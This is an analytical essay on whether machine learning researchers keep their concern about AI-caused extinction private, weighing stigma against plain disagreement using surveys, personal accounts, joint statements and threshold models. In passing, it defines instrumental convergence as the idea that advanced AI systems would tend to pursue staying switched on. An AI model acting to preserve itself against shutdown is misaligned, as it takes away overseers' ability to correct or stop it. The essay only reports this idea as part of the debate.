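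Cremer's *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post that accompanied the paper, says she and Kemp lost "friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over whether to publish it. They had shown drafts to more than 20 reviewers and were on version 28. Some readers, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked the pair privately but said they would not have dared to write it. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears about funding were warranted.

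Several funders answered in public. One offered to help pay for detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another promised not to hold the paper against its authors or their institutions in any decision. A third said that whoever had predicted anger among funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy. These promises deserve some weight, because a funder who broke one would look very bad. But a funder can always reject a critic's next proposal and give some other reason.

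Other readers thought the paper had met resistance because it was poorly argued. One asked whether the threat to its authors' funding was "real or imagined", and what it meant to say that people had tried to prevent publication. The same reader argued that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of harmful and mistaken arguments, but said this paper did not justify firing anyone or cutting their funding. Another objected that money should never depend on agreement with the funder. Funders with that responsibility would have to decide which criticisms of their own beliefs were mistaken, and sceptical professors are in the same position when they judge a candidate who works on extinction.

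Cremer and Kemp's evidence resembles Krueger's. In both cases, the people who describe the pressure give their own names but not the names of those who applied it, and nobody identifies a lost grant. Cremer and Kemp's account is more specific because it concerns one paper and includes broken working relationships, though honest disagreement may have ended some of those. They published the paper despite the consequences they feared. Cremer's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) still introduced Kemp as a member of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in a field she described as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs".

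Members of the effective altruism movement have since argued about whether the case was typical. The movement's defenders say it is unusually open to criticism and ask for other examples. Critics reply that examples are scarce because frightened people don't publish. People who believe in a "doomer" penalty can explain the shortage of known rejected candidates the same way. Both explanations are plausible, but examples would also be scarce if few such cases existed.

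AI ethics researchers more often report losing money and influence than having papers rejected. Gebru made the strongest complaint, that people worried about extinction had come to control AI funding. If a funder prefers safety projects, an ethics researcher can lose opportunities without anyone holding a grudge. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, made the smaller complaint to Scientific American that AI Impacts had left the main AI ethics conferences out of its survey. That omission could make the field look more worried than it is, but it does not deprive any particular researcher of a job.

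Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the harms of large language models. She says the company fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. The case shows that an AI company may part with a researcher who criticises its technology. The paper concerned present harms and the dispute was with her employer, so the case is not evidence that people who fear extinction punish those who don't.

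### The most pessimistic safety researchers

Some of the harshest criticism of people who think extinction is very likely comes from other safety researchers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with people who all took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Many of them criticised MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Nobody from MIRI took part, so the project could not include much of MIRI's perspective.

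This is weak evidence that the safety community marginalises pessimists. The interviewer had invited several people from MIRI, but none was available, and the respondents may have thought that MIRI's arguments or research plans were poor. A researcher who criticises an institute can still be glad to hire someone who used to work there.

Pessimists may miss out on safety jobs even if nobody dislikes them. Many of the best-funded posts are at companies that build frontier models, and someone who wants that work to stop may refuse to apply or may make an awkward employee. Similarly, donors whose fortunes depend on AI companies might be more willing to fund better safety tests than a campaign to shut those companies down.

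## Why researchers keep their concern private

A researcher may keep quiet about the risk of extinction from AI even if no committee would reject a candidate for mentioning it, because the decision to speak depends on the penalty the researcher expects. Suppose a doctoral student thinks there is a 5% chance that admitting her concern would spoil her adviser's recommendation letter and end her hopes of an academic career. If she values that career at 100 points, her expected loss from speaking is 5 points. She might value adding one more voice to a large debate at only 2 points, so she says nothing.

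A tenured professor with the same fears about AI and the same opinion of their colleagues may well decide to speak up. Tenure protects the professor's job, so the penalty might be only 20 points, which at the same 5% chance is an expected loss of 1 point. Journalists and politicians also listen to professors, so the benefit might be 4 points. These numbers are invented, but junior researchers do generally have more to lose and a smaller audience.

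A student's decision to voice her concern depends on her own guess about the chance of a penalty. If she guesses too high, she stays silent even when the true chance is zero, so she never finds out that she was wrong. Other students may take her silence as evidence that speaking is dangerous. Krueger's claim that researchers feared for their careers could therefore be true even if nobody's career suffered.

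Some of the benefits of voicing concern go to the researcher, such as a better chance of a safety grant or a job at an AI company. These should matter most to students who already plan to leave academia. A student who wants to stay can tell friends in the lab but not her adviser, or give a paper a more conventional motivation.

Junior researchers may be more likely than senior ones to have a concern about extinction to hide. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* found that researchers with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. If that sympathy correlates with concern about extinction, someone who hears mainly from professors will underestimate how common the concern is.

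### How silence can mislead a whole field

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately hold a view and each wrongly believes that few others do. If 36 of the 100 researchers in a field are concerned about extinction but only seven say so, an observer who assumes that the rest are unconcerned will estimate that 7% are concerned. Each of the 29 who keep quiet can make the same mistake and conclude that only eight researchers, including themselves, are concerned.

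This happens only if people interpret others' silence differently from their own. An observer who knew that only a fifth of concerned researchers speak up could multiply seven by five and get almost the right answer.

The result also depends on how many of the other 64 researchers speak up. If half of them call the idea absurd, seven of the 39 people expressing an opinion are concerned, or 18%. If they are as reticent as their concerned colleagues, only about 13 of them speak, and roughly a third of those expressing an opinion are concerned, which is close to the true share. Silence therefore distorts the apparent level of concern only when one side is quieter than the other. Many machine learning researchers never mention extinction because it has nothing to do with their work, and this silence could be equally common on both sides.

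### The NLP survey of 2022

The best test of whether researchers misjudge their colleagues comes from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in May and June 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Respondents rated their agreement with controversial statements on a four-point scale with no neutral option. They then predicted what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing from five ranges such as 20–40%. If many researchers were hiding the same opinion from one another, their predictions of how many colleagues shared it should have been too low.

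The survey targeted people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 belonged to this group, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified. Americans were overrepresented, and 41% of respondents were faculty members or senior managers, so the survey probably included too few of the junior researchers who have the most reason to keep quiet.

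| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
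| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

These results do not support pluralistic ignorance about AI risk. On both catastrophe and AGI, the average prediction was within two percentage points of the actual level of agreement, so respondents as a group knew how divided they were. The method could detect mistaken beliefs about colleagues, since respondents overestimated support for the claim about scaling by 30 points. They also underestimated by 16 points how many colleagues thought AI could transform society. That suggests some researchers took AI's potential more seriously than their colleagues realised, but the statement was about economic and social change, not danger.

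The average prediction can be accurate even when individual predictions are wrong. If half the respondents had chosen 0–20% for the catastrophe question and half had chosen 60–80%, the average would have been 40%, although nobody had picked the right range. Michael and colleagues also note that people who are unsure may guess near the middle. For an opinion that 36% hold, this would raise predictions and could cancel out an underestimate caused by silence.

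The question about catastrophe also covered disasters short of extinction, since many people could survive one as bad as nuclear war. "Plausible" can mean anything from barely possible to fairly likely, and respondents had different scenarios in mind. Some thought the idea ridiculous because nobody would give an AI system control of nuclear weapons, while others imagined a faulty AI warning during an international crisis. Well over half of those who considered such a catastrophe plausible, or 23% of all respondents, also thought NLP would do more good than harm in future, an optimism people would not expect from a "doomer".

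### Reports of hidden concern

Personal accounts give more support to the idea that researchers hide their concern, but rarely indicate how many do. In 2022, Rob Bensinger of MIRI made one of the strongest claims, that machine learning researchers who became worried about AGI usually didn't tell their peers because the subject sounded weird and colleagues might take it as an attack on the field. He described the penalty as mainly embarrassment, and thought these researchers could have said far more without coming close to having to quit.

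Bensinger was reporting on other people and didn't name them or say how many there were. He also wanted the field to take the danger more seriously, so he had a reason to hope that many researchers secretly agreed with him. He thought people were avoiding the subject when they made some common remarks, such as that AGI is a problem for the distant future or that scientists shouldn't speculate. But some people who make these remarks must believe them, and a listener cannot easily tell who does. Someone with experience at a large technology company replied that researchers there were too busy with everyday technical problems to form views about the far future.

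Vael Gates's interviews fit that explanation better than Bensinger's. Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, according to the *AI Risk Discussions* website. In a talk that June, Gates (2022) described 86 of the interviews. The interviewees had papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and most were doctoral students near the end of their degrees, perhaps the group with the most to lose. Gates's invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, so it should not have attracted only people already interested in them.

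Most of the interviewees had never thought about what AI might be like in 50 years, which Gates put down to a lack of incentive. They therefore could not have been hiding an opinion about it. About 39% had heard of AI alignment, compared with 76% for AI safety. Many rejected the arguments for catastrophe once they had heard them, saying for instance that engineers would test the systems first or could physically stop them. In a follow-up five or six months later, 51% of participants said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, so the arguments were probably new to many of them.

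Gates heard these answers first hand, but the main questions were about AI, not about whether people hid their views. A nervous student might also have hidden them from Gates. The interviews therefore show that inattention and disagreement were common among juniors in 2022, but some may also have been keeping quiet.

Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, drew on between 100 and 200 conversations, most of them with other doctoral students, for *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). He found it easier not to mention extinction risk unless someone asked. When he opened with that risk, people were less likely to take him seriously, and some suspected him of wanting attention. So he talked about technical problems instead, such as the difficulty of understanding what happens inside a neural network.

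Hobbhahn withheld part of his reasoning to avoid a bad reaction, which is a mild form of self-censorship. But he mainly wanted to interest people in AI safety, and he did not hide that he cared about it. He gave talks on the subject and presented a poster at two events for doctoral students. A person can avoid mentioning extinction because it is a poor way to start a conversation, without fearing for their career.

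His evidence about other people's fears is secondhand. He wrote that academics knew safety research could make it harder to publish or be taken seriously. That is a reason not to choose the subject for a thesis, which is a bigger commitment than mentioning a worry in conversation. He gave no example of anyone who had suffered for it. Most of the people he met were more open to the subject than he expected, although the few postdocs and professors among them were more dismissive. He also thought such conversations had become much easier over the previous three years. A commenter who had spoken to 30 to 50 faculty members reported a similar experience.

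Hobbhahn also noticed that some people wanted credit for working on safety and presented their existing research as relevant to it. So by 2022 some academics already saw an advantage in appearing to care about AI safety, though probably not in appearing to fear extinction.

More recent reports are mostly about politics and industry. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argued that people who worry about AI often understate their fears as if they were ashamed of them. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might wipe everyone out. If the guests shared that fear, this was a small case of pluralistic ignorance, since they had hidden it from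 someone who already agreed with them. Soares's account is firsthand, but it describes one dinner and is not about academics.

Before his book with Yudkowsky came out, Soares asked people to endorse it, and most of those who worked in AI declined to comment. Some may have agreed with the book but been afraid to say so, while others may have disagreed or been too busy to read it.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon said after leaving Anthropic that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible but "express fear privately" (The Washington Times, 2026). He said he had heard them do so himself, but his account of their fears is secondhand, and he did not say how many people he meant. They were senior staff at companies, so his account is limited evidence about students. Not all of Coxon's former colleagues kept their concern private. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic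 supported him publicly, saying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%.

Many people treated Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or a marketing trick ahead of Anthropic's share sale. The audience doubted that he meant it, which is a different problem from the one a student fears. University students seem to have published no comparable accounts in 2025 or 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the caution Hobbhahn described has lasted.

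### Why people speak when others do

Admitting to a fear of human extinction becomes less risky as more people do it. A lone student who admits it may look eccentric, but the twentieth probably won't. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modeled decisions like this. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will, which is the point at which the person expects the benefits of acting to begin to exceed the drawbacks. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with tenure. The same reasoning suggests that doctoral students will have higher thresholds for speaking about extinction than professors.

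Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and the two of them bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter.

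In Granovetter's general rule, r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t+1) = F(r(t)). For example, if 20% of a field speaks openly this year, the people speaking openly next year will be those whose threshold is 20% or less. The process stops when the share is the same from one step to the next.

Two machine learning departments could differ like the two crowds. In one, a professor mentions extinction at lunch, a postdoc agrees, a student joins in, and within a year everyone who is worried has said so. In the other, the postdoc wants to hear from two people first, and the professor remains the department's only known doomer. A visitor would think the departments had very different opinions, although they differ only in how readily one postdoc speaks up. Macy and Evtushenko explain in *Threshold Models Revised* that Granovetter's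 contribution was to move attention from people's average level of interest to how that interest is distributed.

Granovetter warned that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a group does. A quiet field may contain many worried researchers who are waiting for someone else to speak, or hardly any. The model cannot be used to determine which without information about people's thresholds, and nobody seems to have measured these for talk of extinction. The model also assumes that people can see how many others have spoken, which is easier in one department than across a worldwide field.

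A joint statement lets researchers voice concern without anyone having to go first. Suppose ten worried students would each speak if at least five others did. All ten stay silent because nobody will start. But an organiser can ask each of them privately whether they would sign a letter, and publish it only if at least six agree. All ten can then sign, even though none of them has become braver or more worried. A hostile professor would also find it harder to avoid ten students than one. If someone famous also signs, the professor can't easily dismiss the letter as ignorant.

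Anyone who reads the published list learns that the signatories are concerned, and also knows that other readers have learned this. Economists and philosophers call this common knowledge. It makes the subject easier to raise because the speaker no longer has to wonder whether the listener knows that serious people worry about it.

### The 2023 extinction statement

The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It says the statement is meant to overcome this obstacle and to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously. The preamble reflects the nonprofit's belief that people found it hard to speak, but it is not evidence of how many did.

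The statement spread roughly in the order Granovetter's model predicts. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the organisers first showed the statement to a few eminent experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed. More than 350 people had signed by the time it came out on 30 May 2023. Hinton, an emeritus professor, had left Google that month to speak more freely. Even he had apparently felt constrained, though because his employer had a stake in the subject rather than because he feared looking foolish.

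The 2023 Statement on AI Risk was a single sentence of 22 words, which made it easier to sign. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. Employees of those companies could more easily endorse a sentence about priorities than a demand that their employer stop work. But some may also have thought a pause was a bad idea, so fear does not necessarily explain why so few signed the earlier letter.

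Many academics signed the 2023 AI extinction statement. Besides Russell, Bengio and other senior figures, they included assistant professors at Princeton, Stanford, Tsinghua and the University of Edinburgh, who did not have the protection of long-established careers. The organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), so the signatories could expect colleagues to know their position. Their signatures show that not every junior academic was too frightened to speak, but we cannot tell from them how many others wanted to sign and decided against it.

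Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. He told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many expressed concern in private. This claim of pluralistic ignorance is in tension with the NLP survey from a year earlier, whose respondents predicted their colleagues' views on catastrophe well. Both could be right, since Hendrycks was talking about a broader group and a more alarming label. But he was promoting the statement and gave no figures, so the survey is better evidence.

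A signature is also an unreliable guide to what someone privately believes. Two days after the one-sentence statement was released, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed it but did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read it as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, all of which deserve attention but not panic. He said he should have focused on the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements. A short statement makes signing easier for people who are afraid to speak, but it also attracts people with milder concerns, so readers of the list could have overestimated how many experts feared extinction.

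It is hard to know how much the statement encouraged others to speak. Researchers talked about extinction more openly in the following years, but AI systems also became far more capable, which gave people new reasons to worry. Researchers would have spoken more openly whether they had changed their minds about the risk or had already been concerned and were waiting for enough others to speak first.

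### "Pacing the Frontier"

Three years later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed another joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It warns that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, but does not mention extinction. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

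The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for companies to coordinate. An employee whose chief executive or chief scientist has signed can expect little trouble for signing too. Some employees may even have felt that not signing would look bad, so the number of signatures could overstate how strongly they agreed.

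According to the 2023 press release, no leaders from Meta had signed the extinction statement, but several signed a different statement in 2026. This is not evidence that people at Meta had been hiding their fears in 2023, because the company's leadership had changed since then and the signers of the two statements were asking for different things.

"Pacing the Frontier" reveals little about academics, because its signatories work for companies and it does not measure anyone's views on whether AI could cause extinction. It might make a doctoral student less worried about mentioning this risk in an interview at Anthropic or OpenAI, but it gives her little reason to expect a sceptical adviser to react more warmly.

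## Whether silence reflects stigma or plain disagreement

An adviser may never bring up extinction simply because they don't expect it. If most machine learning researchers think the same, disagreement rather than fear of colleagues would explain most of the field's silence.

Researchers can have ordinary reasons for saying nothing. Some think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction. Some think it could, but so far in the future that there is nothing useful to do yet. Others are worried but consider the subject outside their job, much as a specialist in medical imaging might fear nuclear war without mentioning it at lab meetings. Researchers in this last group are hard to tell apart from worried colleagues who are afraid to speak, since both keep quiet.

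Disagreement and stigma can coexist. People rarely mock an idea that most of their colleagues accept, so concern about extinction will usually attract ridicule only where many researchers reject it. A survey that finds widespread doubt therefore doesn't rule out stigma.

### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | If fear of a penalty explains the silence | If disagreement explains the silence |
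|---|---|---|
| Confidential surveys | Many more people report concern than voice it at work | Few people report concern |
| Juniors and seniors | Worried juniors speak less often than equally worried seniors | Each group speaks about as often as its private views would suggest |
| Change over time | Open talk can rise quickly while private opinion stays the same | Open talk rises when private opinion does |

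A survey that found widespread private concern would show that not all researchers disagree, but those who stay silent might still regard extinction as outside their work. Before attributing their silence to a penalty for speaking, an investigator would want to know whether they talk freely about other dangers of AI, such as job losses. A survey that found little concern would be stronger evidence of disagreement, if respondents trusted the organisers to keep their answers confidential.

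Interpreting a difference in how openly junior and senior researchers discuss extinction requires knowing what both groups privately think. If doctoral students rarely mention extinction because few of them worry about it, their silence is not a sign of fear. Changes over time are ambiguous too, because a big advance in AI can alter private opinions and make the subject more respectable at the same time. Without a record of private opinion, a rise in open discussion could reflect either change or both.

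### The greatest worry of 4,000 researchers

In what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers, few respondents worried about extinction above all else. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. One open-ended question asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4% (roughly 125) named existential risk. Respondents more often named each of malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

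Some respondents volunteered their disagreement. One was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", but about people using much simpler systems for their own benefit. Another complained that people overhype AI or see it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". The respondents were not answering in front of colleagues, so their answers are good evidence that at least some researchers sincerely reject the concern.

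The 3.4% figure covers only answers categorized as existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. Some of the additional answers had little to do with extinction, such as a worry about making high-stakes decisions with AI that might not share people's interests.

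Even a perfect count of researchers' top worries could not show how many worry about extinction at all. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 10%, but 97 worry more about misinformation, which they can already see. Only 3% would name extinction as their top worry, although all 100 were concerned about it. People also weigh severity, likelihood and timing differently when they choose what worries them most.

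Evan Hubinger has put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, but he also said that "the risk from present models is low", as Common Dreams reported. A researcher who held both views could have named fraud or job losses in 2024 if they took the question to be about AI at that time.

The survey suggests that few researchers consider extinction the most worrying thing about AI. The team's own summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not", which is a stronger claim than the survey question allows. The more limited finding could still explain much of the silence, since people tend to talk about whatever worries them most.

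Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of the others, who more often named hype (10% to 2%). This fits the disagreement explanation, because people who doubt that AGI is coming have less reason to fear it. But according to Tech Brew (2025), researchers who considered AGI inevitable were also more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks, so taking AGI seriously evidently does not make most researchers afraid of it.

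### How likely researchers think extinction is

Many more researchers express concern when surveyed directly about how likely extinction is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on question wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

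This is consistent with the 3.4% that O'Donovan and colleagues found. A researcher can think that AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing an extinction-scale disaster and still worry more about something that seems certain. People can also see both large dangers and large benefits in AI. In a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists perceived both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

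The AI Impacts figures only partly fit the disagreement explanation. Between 49% and 62% of respondents gave extinction-level outcomes less than a 10% chance, so ordinary doubt could account for about half of the field's silence. It is hard to say that the rest simply reject the concern. They might be hiding it, or might see no reason to raise it at work.

The survey's wording may have made researchers look more worried than they are. A respondent who has never considered the question but has to give a number may find zero too dogmatic and choose 5% or 10% to mean "probably not". Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part, argued that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat, according to Scientific American. O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that asking for probabilities conceals how uncertain and varied researchers' views are.

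Katja Grace's reply that her colleagues hold varied beliefs addresses who ran the survey, but doesn't settle whether its wording raised the estimates. Still, the wording would need to have had a very large effect for the concern to be rare. Even if it had doubled the lowest figure, 19% of respondents would still have given at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

### Researchers who don't know the arguments

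Some researchers may be silent because they have barely encountered the case for extinction risk. Field asked his 111 respondents how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. 63% of all respondents and 70% of academics had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such ideas.

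Field suggests that lack of exposure influences how people assess the risk, but their assessment could also influence how much they read about it. A researcher who finds the danger absurd has little reason to study the theory, while someone who is frightened probably will. Stigma could also limit exposure. If senior colleagues treat the subject as a joke, students may never read a paper on it, and would then have no concern to hide.

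A vocabulary test can also underestimate what people understand. Field's terms also included "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. A professor who had never seen that phrase could still have thought carefully about whether machines might resist being switched off. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance.

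Field's survey gives better evidence of the reasons for disagreement. Of his respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly. A researcher who believes any of these has a reason to ignore extinction risk other than fear of what colleagues will think.

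### University and company researchers

The clearest recent evidence of a penalty at universities comes from 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025 about automating AI research, including the possibility that AI systems would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate. One doctoral student said that people who raised such ideas in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the ideas circulated freely in Silicon Valley. A scientist at a leading AI company said that its leaders encouraged such discussions, whereas in academia "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding.

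The student and the scientist both described penalties they anticipated. The student did not report being derided, and the scientist, who worked at a company but was speaking about academia, did not mention losing a grant. They were also talking about explosive progress in AI, which some people welcome and others fear, so a person could seem like a crackpot for expecting it without being worried about extinction.

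The academics in the interviews also had technical reasons for their doubts. One doctoral student argued that language models of the time could not produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem to know too little. Academics in that culture would criticise any bold prediction, and they have seen many predictions about AI fail. But their scepticism was not uniform, as the same professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

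Participants noted that strong believers in rapid progress often leave universities for the leading AI companies, which would make academics more sceptical on average even if no department discouraged anyone from speaking. Sceptical participants also pointed to differing incentives, since companies answer to investors and gain from exaggerating what their systems can do.

The larger surveys do not show that people in industry are generally more worried. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. Field asked respondents to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Industry respondents averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27, though only about 18 respondents worked in industry. Most people in industry do not work at the few companies that build the most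 advanced models, so the contrast in the interviews may be specific to those companies, where researchers see new systems before anyone else and where believers tend to gather.

### Who answered and who asked

Most of the researchers these teams approached did not take part. O'Donovan and colleagues' response rate was 7.6%, and Field's was 10%. About 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited completed its survey, and Field and colleagues interviewed 14% of the 182 people they contacted.

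Low participation matters most if concerned and unconcerned researchers respond at different rates. Suppose 45% of respondents say they are concerned. If concerned people were twice as likely to respond, the true share in the field would be 29%. If they were half as likely, it would be 62%. If many critics refused to take part, as Dietterich did, that would push the AI Impacts figures up. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias, but such checks usually compare traits like country or seniority, because nobody knows the opinions of people who didn't answer.

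Recruitment may also have strengthened the link that Field found between familiarity and concern. Most of the safety researchers in his survey came from a Cambridge fellowship programme on AI safety, where people are likely to be worried and know the vocabulary. Ten participants in the 25 interviews came through recommendations and personal contacts, some of them from the MATS training programme, though the team also asked for people who might disagree.

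The researchers who collected this data have their own views on AI risk. AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues describe their results as a corrective to the AI safety field's attention to speculative dangers, and urge policymakers to concentrate on other risks. Field wrote that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, although he also warned against undue alarm. Krueger, a co-author of the interview study, campaigns against superintelligence. Each team chose questions that suited its view, though this does not make the data false. Extinction will look marginal when respondents can name only their top worry and central when all of them are asked how likely it is.

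### Opinion and open talk since 2016

AI Impacts has polled researchers three times since 2016, which gives a rough record of private opinion. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. In 2023, half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more. Public discussion grew a great deal between those polls. If private opinion changed so little, researchers may have become more willing to discuss a risk they already recognised, as the stigma explanation predicts. The evidence is thin, though, because the samples and questions were not identical, and many respondents may have written 5% just to mean "unlikely".

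Since 2023, some people have spoken more urgently because their own estimates rose. In September 2026, a prominent alignment researcher said he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). People who work on alignment are unlikely to have been hiding a concern about losing control of AI, so his expectations had probably changed. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Stephanie Chan wrote that AI's progress kept surprising her, however often she updated her predictions. Neither statement is evidence that fear had previously kept anyone silent.

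More than half of the AI researchers in a survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which suggests that such caution is no longer eccentric. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey two years earlier, about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, according to Tech Brew. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a person can oppose maximum speed without wanting a slowdown. The newer figure also depends heavily on who answered. Most safety researchers in Field's survey wanted to build AGI "eventually, but not soon", so a sample with many safety researchers would lean towards caution whatever the rest of the field thought.

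If the November majority represents the field, a taboo on calling for a slowdown would be hard to sustain once researchers knew about the result. A student who favored a slowdown could cite it, and a professor could not easily call the student's view fringe. A taboo on talk of extinction could still survive. Researchers can support a slowdown because of job losses, cyberattacks or the power of a few companies, and a department could respect those reasons while laughing at the idea that AI might kill everyone. Answering a survey also takes less courage than speaking at a faculty meeting, so most researchers could support a slowdown in a survey and still say nothing at work.

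### What the surveys asked about colleagues

None of these studies appears to have measured a penalty. Grace and colleagues asked for predictions about the pace, nature and effects of AI progress. Field's nine statements covered AI systems, their risks and safety work, but not how colleagues treat people who are worried. O'Donovan and colleagues published results on risks, benefits, regulation and research priorities. One small category (0.9%) covers worries about the norms and direction of AI research, but the example they give is a complaint that leading research no longer happens in universities.

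The interviews came closest to the subject, but their three main topics were the automation of research, the behaviour of organisations, and risks and governance. Field and colleagues did not count how many participants feared derision or lost funding, so it is unknown whether the doctoral student's fear was common. O'Donovan and colleagues compared answers by gender, sector and attitudes to AI, but not by career stage, so their results do not show whether junior researchers speak less often than senior ones with the same private concern.

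Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed with the statement that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time". If his sample is at all representative, most colleagues would probably not resent a doctoral student's choice of a safety topic. But the statement was about safety work in general, and a professor could disagree with it and still think less of a student who said that AI might kill everyone.

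## How a career penalty could be measured

The evidence of a career penalty still comes mainly from stories, because surveys of what researchers believe do not show how they treat colleagues who worry about extinction. Stories have no comparison group. Suppose 100 doctoral students talk openly about extinction and 70 of them fail to get the academic jobs they want. If 70 out of 100 similar students who kept quiet also fail, speaking up did not hurt the outspoken students' chances. If only 50 of the quiet students fail, speaking up kept 20 people from getting the jobs they wanted. Someone who hears only from the outspoken students cannot tell which is true.

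People also remember selectively. A researcher who tells ten colleagues that AI might kill everyone may forget the eight who answered politely and remember for years the two who laughed. Those who write about their experiences are rarely typical. A professor who spoke out, succeeded and now has an audience, or a researcher who feels wronged, has more reason to write than someone who mentioned extinction twice, met mild disagreement and then took a job outside academia.

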